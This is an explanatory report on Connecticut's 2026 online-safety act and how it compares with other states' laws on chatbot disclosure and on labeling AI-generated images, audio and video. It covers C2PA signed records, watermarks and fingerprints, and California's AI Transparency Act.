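# Connecticut's SB 5: rules on AI-generated content and on telling consumers they are dealing with AI

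## What the Connecticut law requires, in outline

Connecticut Public Act 26-15 is a 2026 state law on artificial intelligence (AI) and online safety. It passed the legislature as Senate Bill 5, and Governor Ned Lamont approved it on May 27, 2026. The official text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections, many of them largely unrelated. Legislators also call the law the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, the name that heads the Connecticut House Democrats' public fact sheet, *The C.A.R.T. Act*. Some sections cover the marking of AI-generated pictures, sound and video, and others cover what people must be told about an AI system before or while using it.

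When one of the big AI video generators makes a clip after October 1, 2026, the company behind it must put data in the file that lets a consumer work out that its system made the video, as far as this is commercially and technically reasonable. Nothing has to appear on the screen. For a Connecticut resident who watches the clip on social media to learn where it came from, they need software that can read the data, and the data must still be in the file when it reaches their phone. The Act does not require the social media company to keep the data in the file or show it to anyone.

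The same resident gets more direct help with an AI companion, a conversational AI that responds in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship across many conversations. From January 1, 2027, the companion's provider must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person would still think it was human, the provider must also tell the user that it is an AI companion, and must keep that notice on the screen or repeat it.

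### Four duties and their dates

Four of the Act's duties bear on AI-made content or on notices to people who deal with AI.

| Section | Who must act | What the person gets | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers of paid AI subscriptions to consumers | Written terms, including limits on use | October 1, 2026 |
| 5 | Operators of AI companions | Notice that the companion is an AI, if a reasonable person would believe it human | January 1, 2027 |
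| 9 | Businesses that use automated tools in employment decisions | A plain statement that the worker or applicant is interacting with such a tool | Tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027 |
| 15 | Makers of image, audio or video generators with more than one million users a month | Data in the file about its origin | October 1, 2026 |

Section 1 differs from the other sections because it covers buyers of AI subscriptions, who already know the product is AI but may not know how much use they are paying for. Before taking a payment, the seller must send the consumer a written notice of the key terms, and the consumer must accept them in writing. For a new subscription, the notice must state any limits on quantity or quality, including limits that the consumer's own conduct can trigger, and whether the seller may cut off or weaken features at its own discretion. For example, a seller would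 have to disclose that a plan allows forty video clips a month and that the company may move heavy users to a weaker model. At renewal, the seller only has to list the limits and powers that are new or have changed.

Operators can choose between two forms of the companion notice in section 5. One is a written notice that stays visible for the whole conversation. The other is a spoken or written notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period, repeated during continuous use at least every hour for users under 18 and at least every three hours for adults. The notice is required only if a reasonable person would believe the companion is human. Connecticut House Democrats omit this condition from their fact sheet, writing that the Act "requires users to be told" when they are interacting with a companion, which is wrong for a companion that nobody would mistake for a person.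 The separate rule against claiming to be human has no such condition.

Section 9 would cover, for example, a job applicant who answers screening questions from a chatbot, if the chatbot's output is a substantial factor in the hiring decision. The business must disclose in plain language that the applicant is interacting with an automated tool, unless a reasonable person would find this obvious. Many tools, such as programs that rank résumés, never interact with the applicant. Section 10 covers these by requiring a written notice before the decision that identifies the tool, its purpose and the personal data it will process. *SB 5 in Five*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the approach as "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment", since the Act does not require employers to test their tools for bias. Sections 9 and 10 took effect on October 1, 2026, but they only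 bind a business that deploys a tool on or after October 1, 2027, so no applicant has a right to either notice yet.

Section 15 requires the maker of the generator to include provenance data in any image, audio or video that its system creates or materially alters. This is the Act's term for data that help someone verify where a file came from. The maker must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to tamper with, remove or separate from the file. The Connecticut General Assembly named one such method, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which uses a digital signature to let software check whether anyone has changed the data. The threshold of one million monthly users excludes small developers, and the rule covers only systems that the public can use for personal purposes.

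A breach of any of these duties is also a breach of the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* explains that the state already treats violations of its Home Improvement Act this way. Only the Attorney General can enforce the four AI duties, so a consumer who never got a notice can complain to the state but cannot sue under CUTPA.

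The remaining sections cover, among other things, discrimination through automated hiring tools, whistleblowers at the largest AI developers, minors on social media, and AI training for workers and small businesses.

Those other subjects have had most of the publicity. The June 2 announcement from the Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), discusses social media, chatbots, employment and training at length but does not mention marks in AI-made images or video. On September 16, Attorney General William Tong published *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), which advises consumers about rights that begin on October 1. Its list for this Act has two headings, one on chatbots and children and one on AI and employment. The chatbot rules do not start until January, and the employment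 notices start later still. The list omits the two duties that did start on October 1, on subscription terms and provenance data. A resident who relied on either announcement would probably not know that the provenance rule exists.

### Metadata, watermarks, labels and detection

SB 5 defines provenance data in section 15 but does not define the other terms people use to discuss such rules. Several of those terms overlap.

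*Metadata* is information stored with a file that describes the file but is not part of what a viewer sees or hears. A phone usually records the date, the camera model and often the location in each photo it takes, and the owner can look these up. Metadata is easy to lose. For example, a screenshot of the photo is a new file that does not keep the original date and location.

A *watermark* here is a signal embedded in the image, sound or video itself. For example, an AI music generator can make changes to a song that are too small for listeners to notice but that the company's software can detect. Because the signal is in the sound, it can survive copying that removes the metadata. How much further alteration it can survive depends on the watermarking method.

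Both are kinds of *hidden marker*, a machine-readable mark that people do not ordinarily perceive. California's law on AI content calls this a "latent disclosure". A *visible label* is a mark that people can perceive without software, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. California's law calls this a "manifest disclosure".

The Act defines *provenance data* as data embedded in digital content, or included in its metadata, for the purpose of verifying the content's authenticity, origin or history of modification. An example would be a record inside an image file that gives the name of the generator, when it made the picture, and a later edit. The definition is not specific to AI, so a news photographer's camera could produce provenance data too.

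The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the rule a little more narrowly than the statute does. Its heading for section 15 is "embedded metadata", and it explains provenance data as a kind of metadata. The statute covers provenance data that is "embedded into digital content" *or* "included in the digital content's metadata", so on its plain wording a watermark should also qualify if it serves to verify where the content came from. This matters for anyone deciding how to comply, since metadata alone is easier to strip than a watermark.

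The remaining term, *detection*, covers two different activities. Software can look for a mark that the maker of the generator left in a picture, which shows where the picture came from. It can also examine the pixels for patterns that AI images tend to have and make a guess.

A program that reads marks can give a fairly firm answer when it finds one. Finding none tells the user very little, because the picture may be a real photograph, it may come from a generator whose maker adds no marks, or someone may have removed the mark. A program that analyzes the pixels instead can check any file, but its answer is an estimate, and it can mistake a real photograph for a fake or a fake for a real one. Section 15 helps only programs that read marks, because it creates more marks to find but doesn't help identify files that never had one.

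### What the Act leaves out

The Act requires a large company to mark its output, but it does not require anyone to provide an AI detection tool, such as a public website or app that reads the marks. However, section 15 also requires the company to include the data in a manner that lets a consumer assess whether its system made the content. A watermark that only the company's staff could read would be hard to reconcile with that wording. The likeliest reading is that some publicly available tool must be able to read the data, but the company need not supply it.

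The law also does not require a visible label. A company may mark its videos "AI-generated," but it complies without doing so as long as the files contain the provenance data.

The Act has no provenance rule for text. Section 15 defines a generative AI system as technology that generates images, audio or video. If a student asks a large chatbot for an essay and a picture to go with it, the rule covers only the picture. The omission looks deliberate, because in section 18 the Connecticut General Assembly used a broader term, "synthetic digital content", which it defined to include text, and it did not use that term in section 15.

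The Act also imposes no general duty to tell consumers that they are chatting with an AI. Its definition of an AI companion excludes a chatbot that a business uses only for customer service, if the business does not market it to consumers as a companion. A customer who disputes a fee with a bank's chatbot may therefore never get a notice under the Act, even if the customer believes that a person is typing the replies. Section 9 would not require one either, because it protects only workers and job applicants.

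Accounts that contradict any of these points are probably describing an earlier version of the bill. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research records that a Senate amendment removed the bill's provisions on synthetic digital content and added the ones on provenance data. BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) correctly shows the bill as enacted on May 27, 2026, but its summary still includes an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office with its own director, which the enacted text does not create.

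Section 18 could partly close one of the gaps. It sets up a working group of outside experts, legislators and state officials, whose tasks include proposing legislation that would require social media platforms to provide a signal when they display synthetic digital content. The group must report by February 1, 2027. Its proposals will not be binding unless the legislature enacts them, but such a law would put the duty on the company that shows the content to viewers, who would no longer need special software to find out what the file contains.

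## 2018 to 2025: the first laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves

Between 2018 and 2025, four states other than Connecticut passed laws requiring an interaction notice, a statement telling people that they are chatting with AI, in at least some everyday dealings between businesses and consumers. Connecticut's Act has no general requirement to give customers this notice. California's law applies when someone uses a bot to deceive people in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Utah's applies mainly when a customer asks, and Maine's applies when a chatbot could pass for a person. Colorado's would have required a notice in nearly every conversation, but it never took effect.

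One example can illustrate all four. An online shoe shop has named its support chatbot Emma. The chatbot runs on generative AI, writes in a friendly, natural style, and is not labeled as AI. A customer opens the chat to ask about a late parcel.

### California, 2018: intent to deceive

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 1001* on September 28, 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* describes California as the first state with such a disclosure requirement. The law defines a bot as an automated online account on which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The law firm Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam account on Twitter as an example.

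The California law is narrow because it requires two kinds of deception. The person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The goal must also be to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law does not specify when the disclosure must be made. The duty falls on whoever uses the bot, not on the service providers of online platforms, such as web hosts.

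The shop therefore doesn't have to disclose that Emma is a chatbot when Emma answers the question about the parcel. The human name may suggest that the shop wants customers to think Emma is a person, but the shop isn't deceiving the customer about the parcel or trying to sell anything.

That would change if the shop had programmed Emma to recommend waterproof boots with the line "I wore mine all winter". The shop would then be using a pretend person to make a false recommendation more believable, which is close to the main thing the law prohibits. But a language model can make up such a line without anyone at the shop intending it, and a violation would then be hard to prove. It is also unclear whether a chat window on a shop's own website is an "account". The law firm Steptoe, in *No Bots About It*, treated the law as relevant to companies that use chatbots to sell goods.

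In 2025 two members of the California Assembly, Lori Wilson and Mia Bonta, tried to broaden the law. According to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, their Assembly Bill 410 would have required a bot to disclose that it is not human before any interaction, which would have covered Emma's first message. The Assembly passed the bill, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a Senate committee held it on August 29.

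### Utah, 2024 and 2025: when the customer asks

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). Mondaq's *New Utah AI laws change disclosure requirements and identity protections* describes the act's two disclosure rules. If a consumer asked, a business had to disclose that its generative AI was not human. People in occupations that need a state license or certificate, such as lawyers and therapists, had to disclose this even if no one asked.

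A year later, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) narrowed both duties. Since the amendments took effect on May 7, 2025, the consumer must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or AI. The shop must disclose that Emma is AI if its customer types "Are you a real person?", but probably not if the customer types "You've been so helpful, Emma, have you worked there long?", even though this customer clearly believes that Emma is human.

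Licensed professionals now have to disclose their use of AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalized advice, such as legal or medical advice, that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. For example, a therapist must disclose that a chatbot is AI if it asks new patients about their symptoms, but not if it only gives out the office address. The professional must disclose this before a written interaction or at the start of a spoken one.

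The "supplier" must answer the customer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) notes that a supplier can be a company that never deals directly with consumers. The rules cover only AI that produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight, so they don't apply to a chatbot that offers a fixed menu of answers.

Utah also gives businesses a reason to disclose before anyone asks. The state cannot bring an enforcement action under the disclosure rules if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. A business can't be certain that a language model will answer correctly every time a customer asks whether it is AI, and the state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. A permanent "AI assistant" label removes that risk at almost no cost, so some cautious companies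 will probably tell every customer, even though the law only requires disclosure on request.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is due to expire on July 1, 2027. The legislature put the 2025 disclosure rules in a separate chapter of the code, so that date does not apply to them.

### Colorado, 2024: every consumer, unless it is obvious

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained the broadest interaction notice of the four, though it is better known for its rules against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. According to Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of an artificial intelligence system to consumer* (2026), the statute applied to any company that deployed, sold or otherwise made available an AI system "intended to interact with consumers". The company had to ensure that each consumer who interacted with the system was told it was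 AI. Under this wording, a shop that used a chatbot and the company that sold it the chatbot could both have had this duty.

The law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp notes that the notice was required whether or not the system was high-risk, with an exception if it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they were interacting with AI. The customer did not have to ask, and the state did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. The shop would have had to tell every customer that Emma was AI, because a friendly chat with someone called Emma does not make this obvious. If the shop had named the chatbot "ShoeBot" and given it a robot icon, it could have argued that the exception applied.

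Colorado's 2024 Act will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) explains. Legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Accounts disagree about whether the replacement kept the general notice. State Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, told reporters that the new one preserved the basic premise: "You have to notify the consumer that they're interacting with AI" (KUNC, *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology works*, 2026).

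Colorado's signed text is narrower than that description. It requires a notice only when a business uses automated technology to materially influence a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's access to things like education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The notice must tell the consumer that the business uses the technology in the decision, and a prominent public posting or a nearby link is enough. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants would have to give this notice, but a shop that uses Emma to trace parcels would not. The law also excludes chat tools that answer consumers' questions, if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use.

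Lawyers who have compared Colorado's two acts agree that the replacement drops the general notice. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) finds "no equivalent general-purpose disclosure obligation" in it. In Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026), the privacy lawyer David Stauss includes disclosures about non-human systems among the parts that legislators removed.

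Some of the confusion may come from a second Colorado law, the Chatbot Safety Act, signed two weeks later. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) describes both laws but lists a duty to tell users that they are "interacting with AI and not humans" only under the second. Like the first law, the Chatbot Safety Act applies from January 1, 2027. It covers publicly available AI whose primary purpose is to simulate conversation. It probably would not cover Emma, since BillTrack50's *Concerning requirements for an operator of a conversational artificial intelligence service* (2026) lists commerce-related assistance among the act's exceptions.

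### Maine, 2025: when a reasonable consumer could be misled

Governor Janet Mills signed Maine's law on June 12, 2025. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits a person or business from using an AI chatbot in trade or commerce in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that it is human, unless that person or business discloses that it is not. The law does not specify when the notice must appear, although a notice given well into a conversation would do little to prevent the mistake.

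Maine doesn't need to prove that the business intended to mislead anyone, which is the main difference from California. Its law is also wider than Utah's in one respect, because it covers "any other computer technology" as well as AI chatbots (Counsel Stack, *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot*, 2026). A fixed-menu chatbot with a human name and photograph could therefore need a notice. A business that fails to give one may face enforcement under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to BABL AI's *Maine Passes New Laws to Address AI-Driven Harassment and Deception*.

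Emma would very likely need a notice, since its human name and natural replies could lead a reasonable customer to think a member of staff was typing. The shop could also avoid the duty by redesigning the chatbot so that nobody would mistake it for a person.

Maine's test resembles Colorado's repealed test but gives a different result in unclear cases. Suppose the shop renames its chatbot "Support" and makes its replies short and neutral, so that customers can't tell whether it is a person or AI. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required a notice, because it would not be obvious that "Support" was AI. In Maine, the shop could argue that it had not led anyone to believe "Support" was human.

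### The shop's duties compared

The table shows, for three situations, whether each law requires the shop to disclose that Emma is AI. In the second, the shop has deliberately programmed Emma to claim personal experience of the boots.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Customer asks about a parcel | Emma uses a false personal story to sell boots | Customer asks "Are you a real person?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
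| California, 2018 | In force | No | Yes | Not because of the question alone |
| Utah, as narrowed in 2025 | In force | No | No | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 | Never took effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | Starts January 1, 2027 | No | No | No |
| Maine, 2025 | In force | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |

A "no" means only that the law in that row does not require a notice. The false story about the boots could still break a state's ordinary rules on deceptive selling, and Utah law expressly bars businesses from defending against a consumer protection claim by arguing that their AI made the statement.

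### Notice always, on request, or only where a chatbot would fool people

The best reason to always require a notice is that it protects customers who never suspect they are talking to a chatbot. The rule is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can open the shop's chat and look for the notice without proving what the shop intended or what its customers believed. But many people will see a notice they don't need, although Colorado's exception for obvious cases would have removed some of these.

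Requiring notice only on request costs businesses less and still informs the customers who ask. It also prevents arguably the worst case, a false answer to a customer who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person. But customers are less likely to ask when a chatbot convincingly imitates a person, so the rule gives the least protection to those who are most thoroughly fooled. Utah partly makes up for this by requiring notice without a request in high-risk professional work.

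A rule like Maine's targets the deception itself. It leaves alone businesses whose chatbots nobody would mistake for a person, and it gives the others a reason to make theirs less misleading. The drawback is uncertainty, because a business has to predict what a reasonable customer would believe. More chatbots will need a notice as their writing becomes harder to tell from a person's, but fewer will if customers come to assume that every support chat is AI. California's law applies the same idea more narrowly. Its intent requirement spares businesses that mislead people by accident, but leaves those people without a notice.

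Legislators in these states mostly moved away from requiring notice in every case. Utah narrowed its rules after a year, Colorado repealed its general notice requirement before it took effect, and California's attempt to pass one stalled in 2025, although the state has since passed a separate law on business chatbots that takes effect in 2027. Connecticut's legislators also considered a general notice requirement and left it out. The narrower requirements they enacted use both "reasonable person" tests. The test for AI companions is close to Maine's, and the test for automated hiring tools is the one from Colorado's repealed Act.

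## 2021 to 2025: provenance standards, watermarks and California's first labeling law

Labeling an AI-generated picture is harder than having a chatbot identify itself during a conversation, because people copy, crop and forward pictures, and most viewers never visit the site that made them. Information about a picture's origin has to be embedded in the picture, or viewers need a way to look it up later. Engineers had worked on both approaches for several years before California's legislators passed the state's first law on the subject in 2024.

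The best-known result of that work is the C2PA standard. According to AgentWiki, the coalition behind it was founded in February 2021 by Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. It drew on two older projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The original concern was real journalism, and marking AI output came later. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that their fellow researchers at Microsoft wanted audiences to be able to check that a news report had reached them unaltered.

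### How a signed record works

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a photo of a flooded street in New Haven. If the company that runs the generator follows the C2PA standard, its software adds a record to the file before the user downloads it. C2PA's engineers call this record a manifest, and its public name is a Content Credential.

The software starts by writing statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists twenty standard kinds, and every record must contain two of them. One describes what someone did to the file. For the flood photo, the software would record there that the file is new and that an AI model made it, and would usually add the tool's name and the time.

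The other required statement ties the record to this particular picture with a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. SHA2-256, one of the functions the standard uses, produces 256 bits however large the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

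The hash can't cover the whole file, because the record sits in the same file and can't contain a hash of itself. The software therefore skips the record, and the May 2025 version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification allowed it to skip ordinary metadata too, such as a date or location stored outside the record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes this gap, since someone can change the skipped data without causing the check to fail.

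The software then gathers the statements into a list, called the claim, which includes a hash of each one. It digitally signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. If the forger changes a statement, that statement's hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and changing the claim makes the signature invalid.

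A signature by itself shows only that the holder of some key signed the record. To identify itself, the company attaches a certificate in which an outside certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to the company. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's site really belongs to the bank. C2PA publishes its own Trust List of authorities whose certificates it recognizes. The signer is the company, and the record need not name the person who asked for the picture. The company can also add a time-stamp from a trusted outside service, which keeps the record valid after the certificate expires.

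### An edit and a viewer's check

The user now crops the flood photo and brightens it in an editing program that supports the standard. This changes the pixels, so the old hash no longer matches. Before saving, the program checks the old record against the original picture, then stores that record and the result of the check in a new record as an "ingredient". It adds the crop, the change in brightness and a new hash to the new record, and signs it with its own maker's certificate.

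A later viewer can check only the newest record against the pixels. The original picture is gone, so the viewer has to rely on the editing program's note that the old record was valid. The history can also be incomplete. If the user had cropped the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard and then brightened it in one that does, the crop might not be recorded. C2PA treats the second program's signer as implicitly vouching for the missing step.

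A viewer who receives the edited file by email can upload it to a free public checking site. The site's software finds the newest record, checks the signature and the certificate, and recomputes the hash. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes two good results, both of which mean that the record is intact. "Trusted" also means that the signer is on the Trust List, while "Valid" means that the signer may not be. The viewer would then see that an AI tool made the picture, when it did so, and that someone later cropped and brightened it. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* shows a real example, in which the panel beside a picture of a cat lists DALL-E as the generator, the date May 5, 2024, and a later change of file format.

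The check confirms that a known signer made certain statements and that nobody has changed them since. Even a perfect result does not show that a picture is truthful, so a viewer still has to decide whether to believe the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that the cryptography cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene is real.

Young and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. In one, an attacker takes a screenshot of an AI-generated picture and signs it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took it. Checking software will accept the picture until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers changes.

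The other attack discredits a genuine photo and requires no theft. For example, if a real photo of a flood embarrassed a city official, the official's supporters could use an AI tool to erase one leaf from a tree, and the tool would accurately record an AI edit. A website that reduced this record to the words "AI-modified" would make the flood look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit occurred, along with a thumbnail of the original, because this would expose the trick.

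### What a screenshot or an upload does

Most people who want to remove the record can take a screenshot instead of using an attack, because a screenshot does not keep the record. The checking site shows "No Content Credentials found" for a screenshot of the flood photo, just as it does for a holiday snapshot from an old phone.

Posting the original file on social media can unintentionally have the same effect. Platforms routinely shrink and recompress pictures. If the platform's software also discards the metadata, the record is lost. If it keeps the record, the hash no longer matches the altered pixels and the check fails, even though the picture looks the same to a person. A platform that supported the standard could avoid this by adding its own signed record of the resizing.

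The signature makes it very hard to alter the record unnoticed, but it does nothing to keep the record attached to the picture.

### Reconnecting the picture to its record

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermarking system for images. One program, the encoder, slightly changes a finished picture, and another, the decoder, looks for those changes later. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, a company can use it with any image generator. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images alongside C2PA metadata. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses both because metadata can carry more detail, but a watermark is more likely to survive changes such as screenshots.

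A watermark can hold very little information. It might show only that a certain company's system made the picture, or it might carry an identification number that links to the full record. For the flood photo, the company would put the number in the pixels and keep a copy of the record in an online database. When a viewer checks the screenshot, software reads the number and retrieves the record from the database.

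C2PA has standardized how software makes this request, but it doesn't run a central database or require a particular watermark. In September 2026 its list of recognized methods contained 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026).

A *fingerprint* is the other way to find a picture's record. Software computes it from what the picture looks like, much as a music app identifies a song from a few seconds of sound, and the company stores it with the record. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, after small changes to the picture. The company adds nothing to the picture, so there is no mark to remove. But the match is approximate, and two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way. The method also fails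 if nobody stored the picture's fingerprint.

The recovered record can't confirm that the screenshot is unaltered, because it contains the hash of the file that the company or editing program signed, and a screenshot is a different file with a different hash. The match suggests that the screenshot comes from the flood photo, but somebody could have painted a stranded child into the water afterwards without destroying the watermark.

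Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three methods and found only two situations that justify high confidence. Either the record in the file passes every check, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. The second could happen if a website strips the metadata but doesn't change the picture. They would offer weaker matches to investigators but not to the general public, who might trust them too much.

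| Method | Where the information is | After a screenshot | What a match cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | In the file | Lost | That the signer's statements, or the scene, are true |
| Watermark | In the pixels or sound | Often still readable | That nobody has edited the picture or forged the mark |
| Fingerprint | In a database | Often still matches | That the two pictures are the same and not merely similar |

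Watermark detection is also probabilistic, so a decoder sometimes misses a mark or finds one that isn't there. Skilled attackers can remove a mark, or copy one onto a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. A public decoder makes removal easier, because attackers can alter a picture slightly, test it and try again until the mark disappears. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several different watermarks, before they open a decoder to everyone. This advice is hard to reconcile with laws that require a public detection tool.

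### What a missing mark means

A picture without a mark may still be AI-generated. OpenAI says its checking tool may find nothing in a picture that its own systems made, for example because the picture is older than the marks, came from a product that doesn't add them, or lost its metadata and had its watermark damaged by editing. The tool also doesn't look for pictures made by other companies' AI.

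A missing mark does not show that a picture is fake either, although C2PA is less clear about this. Its deployment guidance advises organizations to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". In its general explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such content, but then warns against assuming anything from the lack of a credential alone. That warning is the better advice for now, because most genuine pictures have no signed record. The first consumer camera to add one, Leica's M11-P, only came out in October 2023.

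*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that stripping marks would be pointless only if viewers regarded every unmarked picture as suspect. That would be reasonable only if nearly all pictures, including real ones, carried marks. Until then, that suspicion would hurt people like a witness who films police violence on an old phone that doesn't add marks.

### California's AI Transparency Act as passed in 2024

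The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as Senate Bill 942, turned these techniques into legal duties. It applied to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. The act did not say that these visitors or users had to be Californians. Its definition of generative AI included text, but the marking duties covered only images, video and audio. It exempted products that offer exclusively games, films, television or similar experiences that users do not generate.

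The central duty was the hidden marker. A provider had to put one in every image, video or audio file that its system created, whether or not the user wanted it. As far as technically feasible and reasonable, the marker had to convey four things:

- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

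The company behind the flood photo could put all four details in a C2PA record. However, the act also required the marker to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and a screenshot removes a C2PA record. A watermark is harder to remove but can't hold all the details. The act allowed the marker to convey the information through a link to a permanent website, and a watermark with an identification number could serve as that link. A provider that used both methods would therefore probably have had the best case for compliance. The act named neither method but required consistency with "widely accepted industry standards", whereas Connecticut's later law names C2PA.

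Young and colleagues object that engineers can't meet the permanence standard, because novices can easily remove visible labels and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best watermarks. This is a fair criticism of the law's ambition but less so of its text, which required permanence only "to the extent it is technically feasible." The more practical problem is that a provider could not tell how much resistance to removal a court would consider feasible.

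A provider had to offer users the option of a visible label, but if the person who made the flood photo declined, the picture could circulate without one. A label had to identify the content as AI-generated, be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person, and meet the same permanence standard as the hidden marker. The duty to offer a label also covered content that the system had only altered. The sentence requiring the hidden marker mentioned only content the system "created", so it is less certain that a real photograph with an AI edit needed the marker.

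Each provider also had to supply a free AI detection tool that let users upload a file or paste a link to find out whether that provider's system had made or altered the content. The tool had to show any data it found about the system of origin, and other companies' software had to be able to use it automatically. It could not reveal data that might identify the person who made the content, and the provider could not keep uploaded files longer than necessary. The legislature partly anticipated the problem with public decoders and let providers limit access where they could demonstrate a security risk.

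One provider's tool did not have to recognize another's pictures. A viewer who did not know the flood photo's source might have had to try several tools, and if none of them found a mark, the viewer still would not have known why.

The act also covered AI systems licensed to other companies. A provider had to require by contract that the licensee preserve the system's ability to add hidden markers. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. For example, a greeting-card company that built its app on a licensed image generator could not turn off the markers, even to make its files smaller.

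The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day in violation counted separately. A provider that ignored a duty for 30 days would have faced at least $150,000 in penalties. The act did not specify whether each unmarked picture would also be a separate violation, which would greatly increase the total for a generator with millions of users. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could bring a case. They could obtain a court order and legal fees, but no penalty, against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its license.

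### The 2025 amendment

The act was due to start on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, delayed the start to August 2, 2026. It also extended the law beyond makers of AI systems to companies that distribute pictures or AI models, or that build cameras. Legislators revised the act again in September 2026.

AB 853 would require large online platforms, from January 1, 2027, to check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. It defined these platforms as social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. A platform would have to tell users whether such data is available, which AI system or device made or substantially altered the content, and whether there is a digital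 signature. It would also have to let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link. It could not knowingly strip the data if keeping it was technically feasible.

If someone posted the original flood photo, the platform would therefore have to keep its C2PA record and tell viewers about it. The amendment would do much less for a screenshot, because the record is already gone. The watermark might still be there, but it is unclear whether a company's private watermark follows a "widely adopted" specification.

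Young and colleagues worry that the rule could also cover too much. The ordinary date and location data that cameras have long added to photos also follow widely adopted standards, but nobody signs them and anyone can edit them. A platform might therefore display a forged date in a way that makes it look official. AB 853 partly guards against this by limiting the main notice to data that "reliably indicates" an AI or camera origin, but its separate duty to let users inspect the data has no such limit.

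AB 853 also bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly offering a system that does not add the required disclosures, starting January 1, 2027. This closes a gap in the 2024 act, whose licensing rules did little about models that anyone can download. But the ban has no exception for small systems, so it may cover an image model made by a hobbyist with 500 users, even though the hobbyist is not a covered provider and has no duty to add markers.

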